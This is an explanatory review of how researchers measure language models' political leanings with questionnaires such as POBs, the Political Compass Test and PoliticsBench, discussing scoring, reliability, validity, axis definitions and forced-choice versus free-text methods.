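# How language models are placed on political axes, and how far the placements can be trusted

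## How a model's answers become a point on a political map

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answer questions about taxes, immigration and abortion. Since at least 2023, researchers have given the models political questionnaires and used the answers to place each model on a map with two axes, as online political quizzes do with people. One axis often runs from progressive (favouring social change and inclusion) to traditional (favouring custom, established authority and stability). The other often runs from collective (favouring shared obligations and common provision) to individual (favouring personal choice and responsibility). A model's position on the map is its placement.

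Studies tend to place chat models in the same region of the political map. Kour, Nakash and colleagues (2025), in *Think Again!*, gave ten models POBs, a survey they built at IBM, and found most of them on the progressive and collective side. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, gave a different questionnaire to eight freely downloadable models and found that most leaned left on economics and libertarian on social questions. In both studies, the researchers had to make many choices to turn the models' answers into positions on a map.

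### From one question to a coordinate

The Political Compass Test (PCT), a web questionnaire of 62 statements to agree or disagree with, is one of the questionnaires researchers have used most on language models. One statement concerns whether economic globalisation should serve humanity or multinational corporations. Each statement or question in a questionnaire is called an item. The researcher sends the item to the model with a short instruction on how to reply, usually in a fresh conversation. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a model that cannot see its earlier answers cannot adjust later ones to match them.

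In one example from Debevc and colleagues, the model agrees with the statement on the ground that globalisation has often enriched large corporations at the expense of local communities and workers, and it supports policies that would spread the benefits more evenly. Researchers then have to turn this prose into a stance: for, against, conditional, balanced, or none. Debevc and colleagues add a line asking the same model which of four options, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", best fits what it has just written. Ordered options like these form a Likert scale, the standard format of opinion surveys. Other teams give the text to human coders or a second language model. Many studies skip the prose and ask the model for an option letter directly.

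An answer coded "agree" has no political direction of its own, so the item needs a polarity, a sign that shows which pole the answer counts towards. Agreeing that globalisation should serve humanity counts towards the collective pole, while agreeing with the POBs statement "Political correctness has gone too far in limiting free expression" counts towards the individual pole. Whoever designs the questionnaire sets these signs before any model answers it.

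The next step is to turn each answer into a number. Kour and colleagues give a strong answer 1 point, a mild one half a point and a neutral one zero, with a minus sign for the collective pole, so the globalisation answer scores −0.5. If three more items on the same axis score −1, 0 and +0.5, the four scores average −0.25. Suppose the items on the progressive–traditional axis average −0.6, with a minus sign for progressive. The researcher then plots the model at (−0.25, −0.6), and a reader of the chart sees it as slightly collective and clearly progressive.

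Real studies use more items and more repetitions, and some weight the items unequally, as the PCT does. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (2026) is typical in its outline. It uses 70 items, scores five answer labels from −2 to 2, and runs each model ten times in each condition. Its chart has economics on one axis and progress against tradition on the other. The questionnaire yields four axes, but the study charts these two so that its results can be compared with those of earlier audits, which used the same pair.

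Reducing the answers to a point on the map discards much of the information in them. An average of −0.25 can come from a mild lean on every item, or from strong answers in both directions that nearly cancel out. The point also leaves out the reasons the model gave for its answer about globalisation.

### Why one model gives several answers

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) explains that at every step the model computes a probability for each possible next token, given all the text so far. The software then usually draws a token at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling, so the same prompt can produce different replies. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks a token other than the most likely one.

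A model might answer the globalisation item with "agree" 55% of the time, "strongly agree" 30% and "disagree" 15%. A researcher who asked once would have about a one-in-seven chance of recording disagreement, but over many repetitions the average would settle near −0.5. Kour and colleagues asked every question five times for this reason, and left the models at their default settings because those are what users encounter. In their main experiment, Debevc and colleagues avoided sampling by reading the probabilities of the options directly, which requires access that commercial services rarely give.

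Setting the temperature to zero makes the software always take the most likely token, but it does not fully prevent hosted models from varying their answers. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical essay from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces the remaining variation to how servers group requests. The size of the group depends on how busy the server is, and it changes the order in which the hardware adds rounded numbers. This slightly alters the totals, which can change which of two closely ranked tokens is chosen. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) recounts a demonstration by the company in which 1,000 runs of one prompt at temperature zero produced 80 different texts.

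There is a deeper trouble with it too. A model that is split 51 to 49 between two options looks fully decided at temperature zero, yet a slight rewording can flip it. Debevc and colleagues saw this pattern in the larger models they tested: when they lowered the temperature, the randomness at a fixed prompt shrank, but sensitivity to the prompt grew, and the total hardly moved. They split the variation in a coordinate accordingly:

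total variance = average variance at a fixed prompt + variance of the average answer across prompts

Asking the same question repeatedly gives a better estimate of the model's average answer to that prompt, but even a hundred repetitions don't show how the answer would change if the question were worded differently.

A placement also depends on how the model was trained. Developers first train a model to predict the next token on a large body of text. The resulting base model continues whatever text it receives, so it may follow a questionnaire item with another one. Developers then train it on instructions paired with good responses (instruction tuning), and often on human ratings of its replies. Nearly all placements concern models that have had this further training, because those are the ones the public uses. Debevc and colleagues mention a common explanation for the left-libertarian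 lean, that the people who rate replies pass on their own preferences, but only as a possibility. Each placement applies to one version of a model. When Kour and colleagues compared older and newer models from the same family, the newer ones sat further towards the progressive and collective poles.

### Stance, value orientation and bias

Papers on this subject switch between narrower and broader claims about a model's views. If a model says that the government should raise the minimum wage, it has taken a stance on one issue. If it also favours public provision of housing, health care or pensions, and still does so a week later and in different wording, it has a broader value orientation. *The Potential and Challenges of Evaluating Attitudes, Opinions, and Values* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) bases this distinction on older social science. An attitude or opinion concerns one object, while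 a value concerns many and is usually more stable over time.

Ye and colleagues use terms such as "value" for systematic patterns in a model's responses and make no claim about an underlying psychological state. In the same sense, "value orientation" here means a lasting tendency of a model's output to favour some social values over others. Saying that a model has a value orientation is still a much stronger claim than saying that it chose option B.

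A successful placement describes a model's value orientation. Calling that orientation a political bias requires a further argument that the model departs from a standard it ought to meet. The standard might be the average opinion of a country's voters, equal treatment of both sides, or the developer's own promise of neutrality, and a model can be biased by one of these and not by another. Kour and colleagues did not compare their models with human respondents, and they accept that they therefore cannot tell whether a model's answers deviate from what a society thinks. *PoliticsBench* (2026) tries to break down the label "political bias" into the values and assumptions behind it.

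### Reliability and validity

A measurement is reliable when repeating it gives the same result, and valid when it measures what it is supposed to measure. It can easily be reliable without being valid. In the POBs experiments, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B was the most reliable of the ten models, scoring 0.99 out of 1 because it gave almost identical answers when asked the same question five times. But it also had the lowest score for consistency within a topic, 0.36, meaning its answers to different questions about the same topic varied more than any other model's. This is partly because a model that favours strong answers has more room to vary, and Kour and colleagues add that inconsistency can reflect a nuanced view. Still, near-perfect repeatability does not guarantee that the average over a topic describes a single leaning.

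The American Educational Research Association's *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the reference work for test makers in the United States, defines validity for a particular interpretation and use of a test's scores. The PCT therefore can't be called valid or invalid in general. A chatbot's PCT score may fairly summarize how it fills in the PCT without predicting how it will explain a tax reform to a user.

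*Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on tests for language models, found that the tests' key concepts were often poorly defined or poorly translated into tasks. In *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (2024), Wallach, Desai and colleagues distinguish four levels: a loose background concept, a precise version of it, an instrument, and the individual measurements. They argue that machine learning researchers tend to jump from the loose concept to the instrument. For a political map, the loose concept is something like "the model's politics", the precise version would be a definition of each axis, and the instrument includes the questionnaire, the prompt, the coding rules and the scoring. Errors can enter the map at any step from one level to the next.

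### The argument behind every placement

The remedy for this in educational testing is to write down the inferences that lead from the responses to the conclusion, along with the assumptions they need, and then check how plausible each one is. Kane (2013) describes this method in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*. The argument from a model's answers to a political placement has five premises.

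1. The answers express a stance that holds beyond this prompt. This fails if the phrasing produced the answer: when Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, swapped politically charged terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants", while keeping the policy question the same, models with downloadable weights changed sides in 16.9% of the matched pairs and closed commercial models in 4.2%.
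2. Coding records that stance correctly. A coder can go wrong by filing a reply that sets out both sides and ends on a faint preference under plain "agree".
3. The items assigned to an axis measure one thing. If a model is firmly for free speech and just as firmly against economic competition, an axis that averages the two describes neither view.
4. The scoring gives distances and the zero point a meaning. A model that picks its options at random can land close to the centre of the map, where it is indistinguishable from a moderate.
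5. Another reasonable questionnaire or coding scheme would give the same position. Didenko and colleagues cite a study of basic human values, a neighbouring subject, in which the scores that models earned on a questionnaire had almost no relation to the values in their free-text responses to situations (a median rank correlation of 0.04).

If all five hold, the coordinate describes the model's value orientation.

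Evidence for one premise does not establish the others. Debevc and colleagues ran each model under 300 combinations of language, wording, answer format and option order, a severe test of whether the answers hold up when the prompt changes. But every combination used the same 62 statements, so the experiment does not show what a different questionnaire would have found. A larger sample does not correct a faulty step either. Random coding errors tend to cancel out over many items, but a coder who reads every hedged answer as agreement shifts the average in the same direction each time, so adding items makes the wrong average look more precise.

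Someone who only wants to know which of two models is more traditional can ignore where the zero point lies. Didenko and colleagues gave twenty models their own test of cultural values and found that the models kept roughly the same order when the role, topic, language or temperature changed, even where the scores themselves moved by more than a fifth of the scale. An order that stable is useful, but it comes from a single test and that test's definition of the axes.

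## What the progressive–traditional and collective–individual axes mean

The progressive–traditional axis concerns whether a society should change its customs and whom it should include. People at the progressive end want to open marriage, work or citizenship to people whom custom has excluded. Those at the traditional end want to keep the custom, often because an authority such as a church or a parent upholds it, or because they expect disorder without it.

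The collective–individual axis concerns who decides and who pays. At the collective pole, members of a society owe one another certain things, such as a public pension, and provide them together. At the individual pole, people make their own choices and bear the costs.

The two axes are separate, so every combination is possible. A social democrat who supports same-sex adoption and high taxes is progressive and collective. Someone who supports same-sex adoption but wants health insurance to be a private matter is progressive and individual. A Catholic trade unionist may well be traditional and collective, and a churchgoing shopkeeper who objects to taxes is traditional and individual.

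Kour and colleagues use nearly the same definitions in POBs and list equality among the aims of progressivism. But "equality" can refer to either axis, because equal legal rights belong on the progressive–traditional axis and equal incomes on the collective–individual one.

### Older and neighbouring maps

Two-axis maps of politics date back at least to 1954, when the British psychologist Hans Eysenck published one based on survey answers. He derived it by factor analysis, a statistical method that reduces the correlations among many answers to a few underlying dimensions. His first dimension ran from radical to conservative. The second, which he called tough- versus tender-mindedness, combined positions from opposite ends of the progressive–traditional axis. Tender-minded people favoured racial equality, but also religious education and limits on abortion. Critics objected that hardly any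 attitude belonged to the second dimension alone, and that factor analysis produces a second dimension whether or not it reflects anything real.

David Nolan, an American libertarian activist, based his 1969 chart on theory. Its two axes, economic freedom and personal freedom, both run from complete state control to none. Both therefore measure how free individuals should be from the state, and neither measures attachment to tradition. Two families that want no laws enforcing tradition would score equally high on personal freedom, even if one is devout and keeps every tradition and the other keeps none.

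The PCT resembles Nolan's chart. According to *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, 18 of the PCT's statements measure an economic axis (markets, redistribution and the role of the state) and 43 measure a social axis (authority, individual freedom and social norms). The economic axis is narrower than the collective–individual axis. Compulsory vaccination, for example, puts a shared obligation above personal choice but has little to do with markets. The social axis runs from libertarian to authoritarian and largely measures views on compulsion, so it differs from the progressive–traditional axis. Someone who wants to jail people for sexist speech is progressive and authoritarian, while parents who want the state not to interfere with their religious home-schooling are traditional and libertarian. Debevc and colleagues call most of their models left-libertarian,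 and Kour and colleagues call most of theirs progressive and collective. These findings therefore overlap but are not equivalent.

The American political scientist Ronald Inglehart built another map from the World Values Survey, which has interviewed people in about a hundred countries since the early 1980s. One of his axes runs from traditional to secular values and covers religion, patriotism, abortion and obedience to authority. The other runs from survival values, which emphasize security, to self-expression values, which include tolerance of foreigners and homosexuality and an interest in political activism. The progressive–traditional axis combines these two, although countries often score differently on them. Many formerly communist countries are secular but sit near the survival end, while the United States is fairly traditional for a rich country but scores high on self-expression.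 Each point on Inglehart's map is an average for a country's whole population, so placing a model on it compares the model with countries rather than individual voters.

### State provision and group loyalty

The word "collective" covers two different arrangements. In a country with a public pension, everyone pays into a common fund, so an eldest son can take a job abroad without leaving his parents destitute. In a clan-based society without a public pension, relatives owe each other loyalty, and parents depend on their son to support them in old age. The two societies tend to sit at opposite ends of the progressive–traditional axis, because clan loyalty usually rests on custom and the authority of elders, and a generous welfare state makes it easier to defy both.

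Cross-cultural psychologists usually use "collectivism" to mean loyalty to a group. For Geert Hofstede and Harry Triandis, who made the term standard in that field, people in a collectivist culture belong to tight groups, such as the extended family, which protect them in return for loyalty. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) puts the 24 questions of Hofstede's questionnaire, the *Values Survey Module*, to language models. It describes the individualism questions as dealing with job security and with whether friends and family respect one's work. A model could answer all of those without giving a view on taxes or public services.

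Under this meaning, the two axes of a political map are expected to be correlated. *The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs* (2025) describes the usual expectation, based on Shalom Schwartz's theory of values, that collectivist societies stress tradition and family while Western societies stress openness. Collective values would then go with traditional ones, and a model that was both progressive and collective would be unusual.

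The choice of meaning can even reverse a model's placement. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked three models for advice on ten personal dilemmas, including an arranged marriage without affection and an eldest child's chance to work abroad while ageing parents need support. The prompts presented users from ten countries in seven languages, and two other language models rated each of the 840 replies from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist). All three models were rated individualist overall. One rater also scored the replies separately for personal autonomy and family orientation. They averaged about 4.6 for autonomy and 2.77, slightly below the midpoint, for family orientation.

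Jeripity Venkata also compared the ratings with World Values Survey answers from each user's country and found the models 0.76 points more individualist on average. That figure is hard to trust because the rescaled survey values put some countries at exactly 1 or 5. The study attributes these values to the floor or ceiling of the answer scale, but a national average can reach either limit only if every respondent gives the same extreme answer. The study labels the survey topics as authority, gender roles, divorce, obedience and religion, all of which belong on the progressive–traditional axis under the definitions above.

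An "individualist" in this study is therefore close to a "progressive" in POBs. Without contradicting itself, the same model could tell the eldest child to take the job and support a higher state pension, and two research teams could give it opposite labels. Models that gave individualist advice about marriage were also less individualist about work, where they tended to advise caution and deference when the user wanted to challenge a manager.

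*A Common Two-Dimensional Structure?* (Delespaul, 2025) draws on a third usage, from political sociology, in which the economic and cultural dimensions each have a collectivist and an individualist end. On the economic dimension, socialism is collectivist and capitalism is individualist. On the cultural dimension, conservatism, with its single shared culture and stable authority, is collectivist, while diversity and self-expression are individualist. In this usage, the models that POBs places in its progressive and collective corner would be collectivist about economics and individualist about culture.

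### Five issues that strain the definitions

Researchers have to assign every issue to an axis, and some issues fit badly. Free speech seems to belong at the individual pole, where Kour and colleagues put it, because it protects a speaker's choice against the comfort of the group. But its place on the progressive–traditional axis depends on why the group wants to restrict speech. A law against blasphemy protects custom and a law against racist abuse protects inclusion, so people who oppose both may be at odds with traditionalists in one case and progressives in the other. An item about "free speech" in general does not specify which law is at stake and leaves that open to the model's interpretation.

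Surrogacy, in which a woman carries a child for other people, counts as progressive in POBs. It makes room for new kinds of family, but it is also a contract between adults, which fits the individual pole. Some feminists oppose paid surrogacy as exploitation, and the Catholic Church also opposes surrogacy, for different reasons. One POBs item is the statement that a surrogate who changes her mind after the birth should be free to keep the baby. Agreement might express support for the surrogate herself or distrust of the whole practice, but the item has to count towards one side.

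Environmental rules fit the collective pole by definition, since they limit what people may do with their own cars, land and factories for the sake of everyone else. But POBs puts "Environmentalism vs. Industrialism" on the progressive–traditional axis. Political parties in certain countries group the environment with progressive causes, but environmentalism can also have a traditional motive, as when a farmer wants to keep a valley as it has always been.

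Immigration is clearly a question of inclusion, so the progressive label fits support for it, but views on immigration are harder to place on the collective–individual axis. Some people oppose immigration because they want to keep a generous welfare state for existing members, which is a traditional view of who belongs and a collective view of what members owe each other. Others support it because they think people should be free to work where they like, which is an individualist argument.

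Whether secularism counts as progressive or traditional depends on the country. Where a church has long held public power, separating it from the state is a progressive change. In France, the separation dates from 1905 and is now an established custom. A ban on religious dress in schools there defends that custom by restricting personal choice. The traditional pole always refers to a particular group's tradition, but a questionnaire in English for use on all models has to leave that group unspecified.

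The axes can still be useful, but their meaning depends a good deal on the list of issues, whatever definition the paper gives.

### How POBs builds its two axes

POBs covers 20 topics with 12 to 38 questions each, about 400 in all. Six topics, such as sports and famous figures, have no opposing sides and serve only to detect whether a model has preferences. The other 14 have two opposing positions. Kour and colleagues assign eight of these to the progressive–traditional axis: women's rights, LGBTQ+ inclusion, abortion, surrogacy, adoption, immigration, the environment and secularism. They assign four to the collective–individual axis: free speech versus social harmony, individualism versus collectivism, competitiveness versus cooperation, and socialism versus capitalism. The remaining two, democracy and the risks of AI, belong to neither axis.

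Kour and colleagues asked ten models from six developers every question five times and told them to reply with a single option letter. The options usually formed a Likert scale, with a separate choice for refusing. The researchers then repeated the survey twice, once telling the models to reason before answering and once telling them to reconsider their first answer. Most models leaned progressive and collective under all three procedures. Qwen 2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, leaned less collective than the others, and the researchers saw no sign that a developer's home country shaped the result.

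The progressive half of this finding is solid within the limits of the questionnaire. On a scale where 1 is the strongest possible lean, the ten models average about 0.80 towards LGBTQ+ inclusion, 0.68 towards environmentalism, 0.67 towards women's rights and 0.32 towards secularism, and no model falls on the traditional side of any of these topics. Llama 3.2 3B, which the paper describes as leaning conservative, is only less progressive than the rest. GPT-4 Turbo's average of 1.00 in favour of abortion rights should be treated with caution, because only 9% of its responses on that topic were included.

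The collective half is much weaker. The table gives the ten models' average published score on each of the four topics, with positive scores toward the collective pole.

| Topic, with the collective side first | Average | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation vs. competitiveness | +0.41 | +0.20 to +0.51 |
| Socialism vs. capitalism | +0.20 | +0.05 to +0.29 |
| Collectivism vs. individualism | +0.04 | −0.05 to +0.12 |
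| Social harmony vs. free speech | −0.04 | −0.15 to +0.16 |

On the topic named after the axis, the models are almost exactly neutral. If the four topics count equally, the average is about +0.15, but roughly two-thirds of that comes from the cooperation topic. Without it, the average drops to about +0.07. Preferring cooperation to competition is very different from wanting shared obligations in the political sense. A libertarian who believes in voluntary exchange can also prefer cooperation, and training an assistant to be helpful and agreeable could easily lead it to speak well of cooperation. The socialism topic deals most directly with common provision, and there the models lean mildly to the collective side. "Mildly collective on economics, and favorable to cooperation" would be a fairer label than "collectivist".

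The averages for individualism and free speech are both near zero, but for different reasons. Kour and colleagues found that models tend to give neutral answers on individualism, while on free speech they take strong positions in both directions, which cancel out. Models also take strong positions in both directions on competitiveness, so some strong answers cancel out in its +0.41 average too.

There is some evidence that the four topics belong together. Across the ten models, those that leaned more towards socialism also leaned more away from individualism, and individualism clustered with competitiveness and free speech. This evidence is weak because the sample is small and several of the models come from the same families. The same analysis found that views on immigration and secularism were closely associated with caution about AI, although these topics don't obviously belong on one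 axis. The team suspects that biases in the training data explain this association.

Another problem is that Llama 3.3 70B, one of the ten models tested, also wrote the questions. Kour and colleagues prompted it for batches of eight, then checked the grammar, the relevance and the direction of each answer option by hand. Its answers were the most strongly opinionated, with an average strength of 0.79 out of 1, against 0.36 to 0.69 for the other models. A model that drafts a questionnaire also frames the disputes, and may do so in terms that make it more likely to take a side. The high score could still be a coincidence, and a smaller Llama model was among the more neutral.

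Kour and colleagues acknowledge that no outside experts or human respondents checked the questions for balance. They advise readers to compare models with each other and not to treat the positions as absolute, but a chart that shows nearly every model in one corner encourages readers to treat them as absolute. If the questions make the progressive answer sound reasonable and the traditional one harsh, all ten models shift in the same direction, and comparing them would not reveal the bias.

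The prompt has a smaller flaw that could affect placement on the collective–individual axis. Kour and colleagues included two worked examples to show the models the answer format, and they describe these examples as coming from unrelated domains. But one asks whether taxes on high-income individuals should rise, and its sample answer is "Yes, slightly". In the version with reasoning, the sample answer adds that higher taxes on the wealthy can fund essential services and reduce inequality. Every model's prompt therefore contained a mildly collective answer to a political question. The effect may be small, but the models' lean on this axis is also small, so the example might have influenced it.

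### Whether the poles are opposites

Using a single axis assumes that moving towards one pole means moving away from the other. POBs builds this assumption into its answer options, so its results cannot test it. A person who says that people should look after both themselves and their neighbours will score near zero, as will a person who cares about neither.

In *PoliticsBench*, Rohan Khetan and Ashna Khetan scored the poles separately, which avoided the problem at the first stage of measurement. They had eight models play a character in 20 political scenarios, each with four steps. In one scenario, a city installs AI cameras to combat muggings. The model first describes its reaction, then weighs street safety against privacy when a campaign group asks it to sue. In the third step, crime has fallen but the character receives a warning for a minor offence. In the fourth, the police wrongly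 interrogate the character as a suspect. At each step the model writes private thoughts and a public response, and at the end it reflects on the exercise out of character.

Three language models then rated every reply from 0 to 20 on how strongly it displayed each of ten traits. Two of the three, Grok and Claude, were also among the models being tested. Five traits count as conservative and five as liberal. The researchers calculate an overall score by subtracting 10 from each rating, multiplying by the trait's weight and adding up the results. The total runs from −100 (right) to +100 (left). The last column of the table is calculated this way from the average ratings of the eight models.

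| Trait | Weight | Average rating | Points added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tradition orientation | −1.125 | 9.31 | +0.8 |
| Authority deference | −1.125 | 6.42 | +4.0 |
| Moral certainty | −1.0 | 13.69 | −3.7 |
| Risk aversion | −0.875 | 10.85 | −0.7 |
| Individual responsibility | −0.875 | 14.03 | −3.5 |
| Progress orientation | +1.0 | 13.49 | +3.5 |
| Egalitarianism | +1.125 | 14.51 | +5.1 |
| Openness to difference | +1.125 | 13.30 | +3.7 |
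| Collective responsibility | +0.875 | 14.24 | +3.7 |
| Nuanced pragmatism | +0.875 | 14.99 | +4.4 |

Individual and collective responsibility both average just over 14, the level at which the researchers count a trait as strongly present. If the two were opposites, a model that scored 14 on one should score about 6 on the other. The two nearly cancel in the overall score, so a model that stresses both kinds of responsibility gets about the same result as a model that ignores both. Progress and tradition look more like opposites, with averages of 13.5 and 9.3, though a tradition score so close to the midpoint hardly shows a rejection of tradition.

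There are two reasons for caution. First, the judges may partly have recorded which values a model discussed rather than which it preferred, because the scenarios deliberately stage a conflict between values and a long reply that takes both sides seriously will display both. Second, the two kinds of responsibility behave like opposites when models are compared. Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, scored 17.4 on individual and 8.2 on collective responsibility, while Llama scored 12.6 and 15.6. Across the eight models, the two averages correlate at about −0.96, and still at about −0.67 without Grok. A single axis can therefore order these models sensibly, even though it misdescribes what most of them said, which was that both kinds of responsibility matter.

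The weights need as much scrutiny as the ratings. Nuanced pragmatism, the tendency to balance competing values, counts as a liberal trait, and moral certainty counts as a conservative one. Neither trait obviously belongs to one side, since socialists can be morally certain too. Yet nuanced pragmatism alone accounts for about a quarter of the models' average overall score of +17.2. When the researchers tested their judges on a reply written to be balanced, it scored +15.5, and a rule that counts balance as left-wing would produce that kind of result.

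Seven of the eight models had positive overall scores. Grok was the exception, but the paper gives three different overall figures for it (−7.8, −17.8 and −22.7), and the first does not differ significantly from zero. Some trait averages in the text also differ from those in the full table, which is the source of the figures above.

The role-play drew out more than direct questions about the same subjects did. The number of strongly present traits rose from 4.4 to 4.9 on average, with a peak of 5.2 at the step where the model has to weigh two loyalties. Commitment to a position, rated from 0 to 5, rose from 3.1 to 4.5. The models became firmer without changing sides, as their overall lean moved by only 0.6 points on average between the first and the last step. The researchers say they cannot tell how much of that firmness comes from the model and how much from the character it plays.

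The models' positions on single issues are less consistent than the totals, and a label such as "progressive" or "collective" would have predicted some of those positions wrongly. Every model supported letting speakers with extreme views give a talk. None supported teaching gender theory in elementary schools, although the traits put most of them on the liberal side. GPT supported a minimum wage of 25 dollars, Claude and Grok opposed it, and Llama was mixed.

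### How the two dimensions relate in people

Survey researchers have asked the same questions about human voters for decades, with far larger samples than ten models. One question is whether voters' views on the issues within each axis are correlated. Delespaul analysed the 2016 European Social Survey in eight countries, from Sweden to Hungary, and found that attitudes formed an economic and a cultural dimension in all of them. The dimensions were similar across countries, which supports mapping Europeans on two axes, although the positions of parties and social groups on them varied.

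Kurella and Rapp (2025), in *Unfolding GAL-TAN*, found less support for a single cultural axis. GAL-TAN is political scientists' name for an axis from green, alternative and libertarian to traditional, authoritarian and nationalist. Using the European Values Study from 1990 to 2017, they found that voters' views on nationalism, gender roles and the environment were largely independent of one another, even though parties package these views together. A voter's support for equal roles for women, for example, was a poor guide to whether they would accept more immigrants or stricter environmental rules. The structure also varied by region, with gender roles forming only a weak dimension in the Nordic countries and nationalism playing a small part in southern Europe.

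These results conflict less than they seem to, because the number of dimensions a study finds depends heavily on which questions it includes, as Kurella and Rapp point out. Their own data contained too little on the European Union to look for a separate EU dimension. The results still raise a problem for POBs, whose progressive–traditional axis averages women's rights, immigration and the environment into one number. Among western European voters, that number would often combine three unrelated opinions. The models lean the same way on all three issues, which makes the average a fair summary of their positions but also makes them more like party manifestos than like typical voters.

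In *Are Cultural and Economic Conservatism Positively Correlated?*, Malka, Lelkes and Soto (2017) ran the largest test of how the two axes relate to each other. They used World Values Survey data from about 326,000 respondents in 99 nations, collected between 1989 and 2014. They measured cultural conservatism by attitudes to sexual morality, immigration and women's work, and economic conservatism by attitudes to social welfare and private ownership of business. Within each nation, they calculated the correlation for each of the six pairs of one cultural and one economic attitude.

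The six average correlations between right-wing cultural and right-wing economic views were all slightly negative, between −0.01 and −0.06. If these views naturally went together, the correlations should be mostly positive. Depending on the pair, right-wing cultural views correlated significantly with right-wing economic views in 7% to 21% of nations, and with left-wing economic views in 34% to 58%. The negative pattern was most common between views on immigration and business ownership, and it was far stronger in formerly communist countries than elsewhere.

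Malka and colleagues explain this with a contrast between protection and freedom. People with a strong need for security and certainty tend to want the protection of both traditional norms and a state that secures their income. People with more education and money tend to want less of both. On a map like that of POBs, this contrast runs from the traditional and collective corner to the progressive and individual one. Western party politics would suggest the other diagonal, from traditional and individual to progressive and collective.

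The exception is people who follow politics closely in rich, culturally liberal countries. Among them, cultural and economic conservatism were uncorrelated or slightly positively correlated. Malka and colleagues think this is likely because parties and news media tell such people which views go together, but the study shows only correlations and cannot prove this. The average correlations are so small that it is safest to describe the two dimensions as almost unrelated in most publics.

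That supports using two axes instead of one. It also means that showing a model to be progressive does not establish its economic views. Researchers must measure those separately on the collective–individual axis, for which POBs provides the least evidence. A politically engaged left-wing voter in a rich democracy would be expected to hold both progressive and collective views. Models may have absorbed this combination from the plentiful text by and about such people, but neither POBs nor *PoliticsBench* tested that explanation.

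Even people who use the same political axes may understand the labels differently. In *The European Ideological Space in Voters' Own Words*, Gidron and Tichelbaecker (2025) asked people in ten Western democracies open-ended questions about the economic and cultural divides. Different groups gave the two divides different meanings, and many people had trouble distinguishing them. Questions about a specific pension or speech law are less open to differing interpretations than questions that offer only the words "individualism" and "collectivism", as Kour and colleagues did when they also asked the models to state their own leanings.

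## Multiple choice, free text and refusals

A researcher who wants a model's view on taxing the rich also has to decide what kind of answer to collect. Some tell the model to pick an option from a list, some read the probabilities it assigns to the options, and others let it write freely and then classify the text. The same model can be placed at different points on the political axes depending on the method.

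### What each method records and loses

In a forced choice, the prompt lists the options and adds an instruction such as "You have to pick one of the four options." The researcher gets one option per question and doesn't have to interpret it, but loses the model's reasons and reservations. The PCT has no middle option, so forcing a choice also rules out a neutral answer.

Adding a middle option has limited benefit. *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (2025) cites research on human respondents, who choose the middle to express moderate agreement, indecision or reluctance to reveal a view. One study of people found that a middle option made answers more valid on topics where many respondents are truly neutral, but less valid on polarizing topics, which make up most of a political questionnaire.

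Reading the probabilities skips the written answer. At the end of the prompt, the model computes a raw score for every token that could come next. Debevc and colleagues take the scores of the four option labels, discard all the others and convert the four into probabilities that add up to 1:

probability of option i = exp(score of i) ÷ sum of exp(score) over the four options

One pass through the model gives the probability of each option, which would otherwise have to be estimated from many repeated runs. But the formula returns four probabilities even if the model was about to write something else. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the next token is "I", the start of "I don't have personal opinions", and the four options, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", have chances of 1%, 2%, 6% and 1%. After rescaling, "agree" is recorded at 60%, and the likely refusal is not recorded at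 all.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, put 414 opinion questions from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, to six models and compared each model's most probable option label with its written answer. The two differed in up to 66.2% of cases for the smallest Llama 2 model, and the rate fell to 13.3% for the largest. Refusals explained many of the mismatches, since the smallest model declined to answer about half of the questions. But models also wrote a different option from the most probable one. In one test, where the prompt contained a format example ending in "Answer: C", C was the largest Llama 2 model's most probable label about 85% of the time, while its written answers were spread more evenly.

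*Look at the Text* (2024) explains that probabilities were the better measure for older base models, which followed instructions so poorly that their text was often uninterpretable. Chat models can usually state an answer, so this reason for using probabilities does not apply to them. The mismatch rates come from models of 2023 and 2024. Larger models had lower rates, so the rates may well be lower for current models.

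Free text is closest to what a user would see, including hedges, counterarguments and refusals. But the answers have no common scale until a person or another model codes them, and coders make mistakes. Researchers also have to choose what kind of text to request, since writing a blog post that argues a case is a different task from giving a short reply to a question.

### What happens without a forced choice

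Most early studies forced the model to choose an answer. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) found 12 articles that had used the PCT on language models by February 2024, ten of which used prompts designed to make the model pick exactly one of the four options. Some researchers defended this pressure as a way to bring out a model's hidden leanings. Röttger and colleagues objected that if a model takes a side only under pressure, the side it picks is weak evidence of its values. Their experiments strongly influenced how researchers approach the question.

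They first showed ten models the 62 PCT statements and the four options, without an instruction to choose. Two versions of Mistral 7B picked a single option for 75.8% and 71.0% of the statements, and the Llama 2 models did so for 6.5% to 45.2%. The four OpenAI models together gave one valid answer out of 248. All 12 earlier articles had tested some version of GPT-3.5, so most of the early placements of that model probably could not have been made without an instruction to choose.

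Few of the invalid answers were outright refusals. Röttger and colleagues read a sample of 100 and found that 95 emphasized the model's inability to hold an opinion, typically with a phrase such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions". But 63 included arguments for both sides, 22 included arguments for one side, and only 6 were refusals to answer. Counting all 100 as refusals would discard the 22 one-sided answers and 63 that might fairly count as balanced.

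The researchers then tried four increasingly forceful instructions, ranging from "Only answer with the label" to a warning that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die. GPT-3.5 gave valid answers to at least 80.6% of the statements under these instructions, but GPT-4 gave almost none. The Llama 2 models complied with the plain instructions but stopped answering when threats were added. The same instruction therefore affects models differently, which complicates comparisons between them.

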